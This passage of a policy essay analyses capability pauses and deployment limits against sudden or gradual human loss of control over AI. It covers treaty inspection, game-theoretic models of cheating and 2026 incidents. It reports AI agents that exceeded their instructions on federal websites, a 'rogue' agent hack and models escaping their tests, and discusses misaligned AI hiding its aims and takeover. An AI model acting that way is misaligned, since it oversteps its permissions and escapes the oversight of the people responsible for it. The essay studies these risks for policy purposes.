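| No pause, and stronger models raise the monthly shift to 8% | 74% |
| Capability pause, with a monthly shift of 5% | 62% |
| Same pause, but existing models can handle only half of all key functions | 39% |
| Capability pause, plus deployment limits that cut the monthly shift to 1% | 38% |

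In the third row, AI takes over 5% of the remaining functions that existing models can perform each month, so dependence can never pass 50%. A capability pause then achieves much of what deployment limits achieve in the fourth row, and an earlier pause would set a lower ceiling. How well a pause works against gradual loss therefore depends on how much of society existing models could run.

Nobody has measured how far dependence on existing models could go, but Epoch AI's finding that no model met its employee standard suggests that the ceiling is well below 100%. The Gallup surveys suggest that most organisations are still far below it, so dependence could grow a lot without new models. Organisations can also raise the ceiling by redesigning work to suit the models they have. A pause might speed up the shift, because developers would have spare staff and computing power for selling existing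 models. If the monthly shift rose from 5% to 7%, 71% of key functions would depend on AI after a year, almost as many as with no pause.

Reversal can get harder faster than dependence grows. If 30 of 100 key functions depend on AI, there are 435 pairs among them that might also rely on each other. If 62 do, there are 1,891. Most pairs would have no real connection, but if the same fraction were connected in both cases, dependence would have roughly doubled while the number of connections to untangle more than quadrupled. Fading skills would also make it harder to resist, as Subramanyam Sahoo argues in a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises.

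### Remedies for gradual loss

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose slowing it by measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening the institutions through which humans act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the theory is right, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that all of these proposals are inadequate.

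| Remedy | Would a capability pause help? | Is it a deployment limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | A little, since measures would go out of date more slowly | No |
| Tax AI revenue and share the proceeds | Not much | No, though a high tax discourages use |
| Require human oversight of key decisions, and restrict what AI may own | Yes, because people can still judge the models' work | Yes |
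| Require AI output that people can understand | Yes, for the same reason | Yes |
| Make democratic processes faster and more representative | Yes, because reform takes years | No |
| Give people AI delegates to represent their interests | It could hinder, since delegates have to keep up with other AI | No |
| Research how to keep a whole society of people and AI serving human values | Yes, because the research has barely begun | No |

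Measurement can start at once, but it needs a sound baseline. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues assume, all conclusions that rest on that assumption need re-examining. Mowshowitz questions what anyone would do if the measurements revealed a problem. A government would need a response ready, because by Collingridge's reasoning the response gets more expensive while politicians debate it.

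Taxes would ease the loss of wages and might slow the shift to AI by making it less profitable. Mowshowitz favours them but wonders how a tax office would tell AI income from human income once most people work under AI direction.

Human oversight is the remedy that most plainly requires a deployment limit. A bipartisan American bill, the Doctors Not AI Act, would require human review of health insurance denials, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Such a rule is easy to write, but a reviewer with two minutes for each case could satisfy it without really deciding anything. Mowshowitz adds that people will not overrule an AI if they know it decides better than they do and they may lose their jobs for slowing things down. Others will simply let an AI act under their name.

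The best reason to want a capability pause in the gradual case is that human review is meaningful only while reviewers can follow the reasoning they are supposed to check, and each stronger model makes that harder. A pause would keep models from becoming more capable while institutions worked out what good review requires. It would not make anyone carry out the review, so deployment limits would still be needed alongside it.

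### Whether use is harder to limit than development

Mowshowitz asks how people who cannot agree to pause AI development could agree to restrict the use of AI, which he calls "a way harder problem". Competition pushes countries, companies and individuals to use AI, so stopping them would take far more intrusive rules, in far more places, than stopping developers from building it.

*Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, a forum post, takes the same view and criticizes the common argument that governments should require safety tests because stopping AI is too hard. The point of a test is presumably to stop a developer who fails it, so anyone who supports tests but thinks stopping is impossible would have to be confident that every developer will pass.

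Earlier technologies give this argument some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to the fairly small number of competent organisations that run them, which lets regulators know whom to monitor. Control is much harder when the danger depends on what millions of people do with a general-purpose technology, because enforcement has to cover many places and conflicts with people's liberties. The use of AI in every office and household would be hard to control for these reasons, while training the most advanced models is more like nuclear power and aviation.

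But deployment limits may be easier to pass than a ban on stronger models, even if they are harder to enforce. Voters could accept human review of insurance denials long before they accept such a ban. Many deployment limits also don't need worldwide agreement. A country can require its grid company to employ trained engineers whatever its neighbours do, and if this adds 0.5% to electricity bills, few factories will move abroad. By contrast, an army that waits for human approval is at a serious disadvantage if its enemy does not. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore strong for uses where speed or cost decides who wins, but weak for many of the backups that would keep a society able to do without AI.

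His argument is also strongest before a tempting model exists, when there is nothing to stop people from using. The argument is less useful for models people already have. If those models are enough to make a society dependent, limiting their use is still necessary, even though it is harder than stopping development.

### One ban for both forms

David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, whether the loss of control would be sudden or gradual. In a January essay, Krueger (2026) expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years. He thought it could be more likely than not that humanity would then lose its power, either quickly to a rogue AI or through gradual disempowerment. He says other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

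A major advantage of this position is that nobody has to work out in advance whether the loss would be gradual or sudden. It also fits the theory of gradual disempowerment better than the dependence example might suggest. In the theory, people lose all their influence only when AI can replace them at almost everything, and existing models cannot. A ban might therefore prevent that complete loss even if some industries still depended heavily on existing models.

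However, the ban would have to last, and so would the ceiling on what existing models can handle. If those models could eventually handle every key function, a three-year ban with the same 5% monthly shift would end with 89% of functions dependent on AI. Krueger's proposal is most convincing if it also limits deployment, at least for functions that a country could not bear to lose. His essay does not discuss such limits. He would presumably not object to them, but they are a second policy with its own drawbacks and opponents.

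### Adapting without a pause

Other people think slow change gives society time to adapt without a pause. The best evidence for this is the record of environmental regulation. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, yet its operating record has been remarkably safe. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before people started cleaning them up. Advocates of regulation often failed in their first attempt or two, but the harm became harder to deny as it grew, and engineers found cheaper ways to reduce it.

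The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects a global pause as unworkable and disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. It responds to Anthropic's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, so that "societal structures" and alignment research could keep up.

The environmental record is encouraging, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulation can lag and then catch up only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. The article also finds control hardest where the danger comes from how society responds to a technology, and it lists AI among the technologies too loosely defined to regulate neatly. A more important difference seems to be that gradual loss of control would weaken the institutions that have to catch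 up, whereas smog did not weaken the voters, courts and legislatures that eventually dealt with it.

There may also be less time than the word "gradual" suggests. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd thought the process might take five to ten years, and that a researcher known as Davidad expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but human extinction only after ten to twenty. Mowshowitz thought the point of no return might already have passed in early 2025, when the reasoning model R1 was freely available. These are all guesses, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and two more to enforce it would be too late on Davidad's estimate, and barely in time on the low end of Todd's.

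Another argument for adapting is that AI could stay easy to correct. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI would solve gradual disempowerment. In AI research, a corrigible system is roughly one that lets people correct it or shut it down, although the commenter uses the word in a particular sense. Collingridge used the same word for decisions, and a decision to rely on an AI may not be corrigible even if the AI is. The grid company's AI, for example, might be ready to obey an order to stop that nobody dared to give. A system that actively helped people remain able to manage without it would come much closer to solving the problem, but its owner would have to want that help and pay for it.

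### Choosing without knowing which form to expect

Suppose a government has to choose between an early pause and a late one, and does not know whether the danger is sudden or gradual. In invented units, waiting saves 2, because people enjoy the benefits of faster progress for longer. If the danger is sudden, waiting also adds a 20% chance of losing 100, which is an expected cost of 20. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is sudden. The early pause is better when

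20*p* > 2

which means that *p* is above 10%. Now suppose that waiting also costs 1 if the danger is gradual, because dependence deepens in the meantime. The early pause is then better when

20*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 2

or 19*p* > 1, which means that *p* is above about 5%. Someone who considered gradual loss nine times as likely as sudden loss would still choose the early pause, because a sudden loss leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

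People dispute every one of these inputs. The table gives the probability of sudden danger above which an early pause is better.

| Waiting saves | Added chance of losing 100 if the danger is sudden | Threshold if waiting costs nothing in the gradual case | Threshold if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% | 13% |
| 6 | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 2% | Never | Never |

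The chance in the second row is the added risk from waiting until month 9 of takeoff in Gan's base case. People who doubt that a misaligned AI would hide its aims might prefer the last row, since they expect small failures to warn them in time. *Pause For Thought*, an article on the 2023 debate about pausing, gives another reason for a low figure, the overhang of computing power that builds up during a pause. If an early pause creates some of the danger it is meant to prevent, waiting adds less risk than it seems to.

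The net benefit of waiting depends on how much people think they would lose by it. Bostrom's argument about people who die waiting is a reason to estimate a larger loss, and so is the lead that a country uses up if it pauses alone.

The expected loss from waiting in the gradual case may be the most disputed number. Davidson would probably put it near zero, while Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a permanent loss, would presumably put it much higher. If waiting added just a 3% chance of losing 100 through gradual loss of control, the expected loss would be 3. An early pause that prevented this would then be better than waiting, whatever the value of *p*.

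That assumes a pause would prevent it, which the dependence example gives reason to doubt. Suppose instead that a capability pause does nothing about dependence, while deployment limits avoid the whole gradual cost of 1 but cost 0.5 themselves. The government now has four options, with these expected costs:

| Policy | If the danger is sudden | If the danger is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, without limits | 20 | 1 |
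| Wait, with limits | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Early pause, without limits | 2 | 3 |
| Early pause, with limits | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If *p* is below 10%, the government should limit deployment without pausing early. Between 10% and 50%, it should do both, and above 50%, it should pause early without the limits. The threshold for an early pause returns to 10% in this version because concern about gradual loss is now a reason for limits rather than a pause. Limits on what AI can access might also reduce the danger of a sudden loss, which would make them worthwhile at higher values of *p*.

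A government only needs to know whether *p* is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. If its experts' estimates ranged from 20% to 70%, they could keep arguing about the limits, but in this example all of them would favour the early pause. Collingridge would have distrusted this approach, because he thought people decide about new technologies in ignorance and cannot calculate expected gains. Croy replied that they usually know something, which is enough here to tell which side of the threshold *p* is on.

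## What an international pause agreement needs in each case

A government that pauses alone uses up its lead, so the best time to pause depends partly on what its rivals do. If people could lose control suddenly, an agreement has to stop every country that could build a dangerous model, and each country needs a way to tell whether the others have stopped. If the loss would be gradual, the danger comes from ordinary use of AI, and it is much less clear what inspectors would check.

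### Limits and inspections in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train R1, its reasoning model of early 2025. People could keep using R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

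Intelligence agencies and police would find the AI chips that already exist, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips exceed the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban well, but it would not stop someone from secretly doing a smaller run that needs approval.

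Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. At first they would need physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

Because better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on scale, the draft also restricts some research. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the hardest term to enforce, since developing an algorithm doesn't require large, easily detected facilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest adjusting the limit whenever a model matches the best earlier performance with less computing power. They would also build limits into the chips, so that a forbidden run would fail rather than just lead to a fine.

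Under the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition. It would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and use sanctions and visa bans against those that refused or cheated. If that failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden development. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two powers without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead and that inspections could expose secrets.

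### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a slower route called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, in stages. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but the AI Futures Project recommends it rather than predicts it.

| Period | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Agree to move AI chips into data centres that both can audit |
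| Early 2030s | Raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| Around 2040 | Let AI go further once they are confident it is aligned |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan has an end date. Another is that treaties collapse. Russia and the United States had limited their nuclear weapons by treaty for decades, but the last of those treaties was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The estimate for hidden chips is shaky, since *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially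 uncertain.

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explains how the deal in Plan A would deal with cheating. If the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. The scenario's authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

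Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that shared danger does not settle which country gets to lead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which the US government would probably refuse. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The objection is strong because better inspection makes a deal easier to trust without making its terms more acceptable.

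### Whether each state gains by defecting

A more general objection is that each state gains by continuing AI development no matter what the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote this warning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and answer it with game theory.

In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control, which harms both states equally. A safe win is worth 1. Suppose a safe loss is worth 0, and let *C* be the harm to each state if humans lose control, in the same units.

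If two equally strong states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, it wins about 82% of the time under one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. Neither state would then gain by breaking a mutual pause. A state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were above about 8.9.

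| Cost of losing control, *C* | Stable outcomes for equal states |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so a pause depends on trust. The range moves if winning matters less. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause would be stable once *C* was above about 0.8. Agreement is harder for the weaker state when the other has a lead. If the stronger state would win 88% of the time on equal terms, the weaker one would keep to a pause only if *C* were above about 3.6, since pausing would almost certainly leave it second. The stronger state might pause anyway, but the weaker one would then try to overtake it.

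The reply refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Anyone who thinks racing carries a 15% risk of extinction would surely set *C* above 1.6. But pausing is easier in this model than under a real moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence and neither loses anything by waiting. The states also choose only once, so the model leaves out secret cheating and the time it takes to respond.

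A pause agreement depends on how dangerous leaders believe a race to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence includes opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

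### Why the time to respond runs out

Inspection can replace some of the missing trust. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much inspection two countries would need and whether they would pay for it. The paper adds a rival country, six months behind the leader, to the takeoff model from Gan's work on the timing of a pause.

When Gan considers the leading country alone, a monthly ceiling on risk makes that country safer. But if a rival keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the rival catches up while both countries have highly dangerous models. If both countries pause for 36 months and continue safety research, the risk falls to 2.3%. That figure assumes that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from the other. Without this assumption, almost all of the benefit can disappear. A 24-month pause, for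 example, leaves a risk of 79% instead of 7%.

Suppose both countries agree to the 36-month pause, and the follower secretly resumes work. At first it gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Less knowledge spreads as the gap closes, so catching up with the leader's frozen model takes 12 months rather than six. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it catches up, even though the gap between their models has not changed.

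| Month in which cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Value of cooperating, after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The last column depends on what each outcome is worth to a country. Gan assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 before inspection costs, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let *p* be the chance of catching it in time. Cheating does not pay if

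3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In Gan's example, they reach this limit when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

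Two changes would extend cooperation. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it, the risk under cooperation falls from an assumed 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then the pause is so close to its end that the follower could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so cooperation does not break down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

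Monitoring that is enough to deter most cheating may not stop a country that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, that country would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which even at the start of the pause would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay. If one secret advance could end human control, Gan's deterrence standard is too weak, and governments would have to spend far more on inspection than this calculation of national interest justifies.

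The danger that gives countries a reason to pause can also make the threat to restart less believable. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher risks of the takeoff scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower knows this, so inspection does not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

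No evidence supports the values Gan assigns to the outcomes, and the inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. The model also fixes the time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. Gan counts it as a decisive loss if the follower overtakes the frozen leader, although in the same calibration the leader would still finish its takeoff first. The dates are therefore only illustrations. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appears in every variation Gan tries that gives countries any time to respond.

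The window is even shorter between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. Equality between rivals thus makes a pause easier to accept in Roussel and colleagues' game but harder to police in Gan's model.

Plan A's pause would last about five years, longer than any of Gan's dates. But the commitment to destroy new chips if the agreement fails addresses the cause of the problem, which is that countries add chips after signing. If a cheating country could not use those chips, a longer pause would not make it faster.

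### What to inspect when the danger is ordinary use

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would distinguish training from use so that use could continue. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models but protects the privacy of data centres that serve customers. Both choices make sense if the danger is a sudden loss of control, but they also mean that inspectors would learn very little about growing dependence on AI.

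In the gradual case, inspectors would have to look at people and institutions. They could watch a grid company run for a day without AI, count the engineers who know how to balance the grid by hand, or check how long a hospital's reviewers spend on each case. Counting the chips that run existing models would not help much, because answering recipe questions from a million people might use more computing power than running a payment system that a country can't replace.

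Governments might not welcome this, because a failed exercise would show a rival where to attack. Gan cites a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Their argument applies even more strongly to an inventory of everything a country cannot do without AI.

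A country can keep most backups whatever other countries do, so it can run many of these checks itself. States need to check on one another mainly where relying on AI gives a country an advantage, as in war and economic growth.

### Competition during a capability pause

A capability pause shifts competition between states from building AI to using it. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Plan A, in which AI makes growth extremely fast. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times higher after ten years. Neither government could slow the spread of AI alone without losing too much ground to the other.

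Plan A confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Countries also limit growth to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power. These measures are the closest either plan comes to a treaty limit on how people use AI, but they limit the speed of growth, not dependence on AI. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a dividend from the AI economy. Kokotajlo recognises the danger that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". To address this, Plan A would spread AI among many companies and countries and make its training public. That would prevent a monopoly, but governments still wouldn't need their citizens' work.

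The competition would be much milder with present-day AI. If heavier use of existing models let one country grow by 5% a year while a more cautious one grew by 3%, the first would gain about 21% on the second over ten years. That gap would matter economically but would hardly threaten the slower country's survival. The level of AI at which a pause takes effect therefore matters a great deal for gradual loss of control. MIRI's draft freezes AI while many institutions still need people, whereas Plan A stops only when AI can do most of those institutions' work.

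This dependence could also undermine Plan A's protection against sudden loss. The dividend rises with computing power, so destroying every chip installed since the deal would eliminate most people's income. By the late 2030s, each government might be in the grid company's position, afraid to use a working off switch. A rival that understood this would have less reason to fear being caught.

Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI is aligned, Plan A also gives AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy. Giving AI this authority might well be safer than leaving it with people, but if nobody could reverse the change, people would have deliberately given up control of those decisions.

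### Ozone, climate and arms treaties

Gan points out that rivals have reached difficult agreements before, on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. Arms control is the best model for preventing a sudden loss of control because it involves a few powerful countries and large objects that inspectors can count. A 1989 US government paper on START, the nuclear treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, distinguished between gathering information, judging whether a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement would need all three, and Gan's model is mostly about the third.

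The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The harm was slow, but the treaty could control its source because a limited number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Limits on AI chips resemble this approach, but limits on dependence on AI do not, because there is no product to restrict and the only substitute for an AI system that runs a hospital is staff who can run the hospital themselves.

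Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress, with no penalty for missing the target. This approach would not work against a sudden loss of control, because a few months of cheating could be fatal. It is better suited to a gradual loss of control through dependence on AI. Countries could pledge, for example, that their payment systems could run for a month without AI, then test this every two years and report the results. A country that missed its pledge would have time to try again, at least while control was eroding slowly.

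The Paris Agreement is a warning, since global emissions kept rising for years after countries signed it. Governments can at least measure emissions, but there is no agreed measure of dependence on AI. On the other hand, a country that maintains its engineers' skills gets most of the benefit itself, while the benefit of cutting emissions is spread across the world. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply. Many backup measures would meet that condition, but limits on military AI probably would not.

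These differences are a good reason to keep the two kinds of agreement separate. Negotiators may have little time to agree on training limits, and they would lose some of it if they also had to settle how many radiologists each country should employ.

### The July 2026 letter and the response

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

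The main fear in the letter is that AI's abilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That is closer to sudden loss than gradual loss, although fast progress could make either happen sooner. The signatories also want time to "address emerging risks". In Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI complains that this phrase could mean anything from models that escape their tests to machines that replace humanity. He also doubts that stronger oversight would achieve much once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replies that the vagueness is deliberate and helped attract signatures. It may also have made the letter acceptable to people who fear different forms of loss, each of which would need different tools.

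OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that developers may have to slow down to give society enough time "to harden" against new capabilities. This argument about adaptation could also apply to gradual loss of control, but Altman was responding to a break-in. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders went further than the letter. Mowshowitz reports that Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause at once, citing the escaped models and the first viruses created with AI. He was concerned about sudden catastrophe, whether from AI itself or from people misusing it.

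*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September, after several company leaders had called for a slowdown, President Trump rejected the idea because he saw AI as a contest with China. His wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Yet *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting that month. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing in their September talks.

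Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report that draws on the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to hold China back. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept, but we would expect this reaction if Friedman's argument is right.

Trump's objection is about falling behind, so it does not depend on how people might lose control of AI. It would apply equally to a treaty that limited the use of AI in armies or factories. It applies much less to purely domestic backups, such as hospitals that can work without AI.

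## Warning signs and emergency response

Leaders who reject a slowdown today might accept one after a bad enough scare. That would help only if the scare came early, people recognised it as a warning, and governments had a response ready.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument against waiting for such a moment. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even once they were coughing. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reacting, at least one would have reacted in 98% of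 groups.

Yudkowsky argues that people look at one another to see whether to worry, while everyone is trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm. Grace (2021) restates this as a claim about common knowledge, that no development in AI will let everyone know that everyone else considers fear acceptable.

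People can always explain away an advance in AI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they mostly concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. The public also cannot rely on experts to recognize when a breakthrough is near, because experts often miss it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew two years later.

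Yudkowsky's essay was about the approach of human-level AI. Loss of control might be different because accidents have victims who complain, and people who expect weaker systems to fail first hope that it will be. A commenter on the essay imagined an "AI Chernobyl" that would immediately change public attitudes. Such an accident would have to be bad enough to move people, mild enough to survive, and early enough that they could still act on it.

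### What the incidents of 2026 set off

The break-in at Hugging Face came close to meeting those conditions. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

OpenAI then began rewriting its safety rules and asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models while it reviewed cases of agents exceeding their instructions on federal websites.

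Governments responded mostly by investigating. California's attorney general opened an inquiry and subpoenaed OpenAI, while President Trump laid out a safety framework under which companies regulate themselves (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

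After the incident, politicians still disagreed about a Californian AI safety bill from 2024 that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Eight members of Congress had opposed the bill because they considered its concerns "hypothetical", and the governor had vetoed it. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that events had proved the critics wrong. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

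Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in expecting embarrassment to keep people from voicing alarm about AI. The heads of leading AI companies now say publicly that development may need to slow, and more than a thousand of their employees have signed a letter about it. But he seems to have been right that the warning signs would remain open to dispute. People who agreed on the facts still reached different conclusions, ranging from a slowdown to self-regulation.

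Events gave slightly more support to the hope of learning from small failures, because a small failure came first and OpenAI changed its behaviour. But the warnings in May and June had changed very little, and outsiders could learn only part of what had happened. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the METR investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which a regulator would most need to know before the next incident.

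### Measuring a slow loss

A gradual loss of control may never involve a break-in, so people would have to notice it in statistics. Several measurements could count as warning signs, but each also has a harmless explanation.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often staff overrule an AI system | Almost never | The system makes fewer mistakes |
| People who can do a job without AI | Too few to cover one shift | The job needs fewer people |
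| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Falling every year | Profits are growing faster |
| Time an office needs to recover from an AI outage | Getting longer | The office now handles more work |

The harmless explanation will often be at least partly true. If a hospital's doctors rarely overrule an AI system, the system could be excellent or the doctors could be inattentive, and the overruling rate would be low either way. The hospital could find out by slipping in some cases with known errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

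Small changes are also easy to accept one at a time. Suppose that 90% of a country's key services can run for a week without AI, and that this figure falls by 3 percentage points a year. An alarm triggered by any annual drop of more than 5 points would not go off in 15 years, even though the figure would have fallen to 45%. An alarm triggered by any figure below 70% would go off in year seven. Governments therefore need to set the minimum level before they get used to a lower one.

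Someone also has to be responsible for the total across ministries. A health ministry might know only about hospitals and a finance ministry only about taxes, and each could reasonably regard its own figure as a minor problem. Each might also be reassured by the other's calm, like the students in the smoke experiment.

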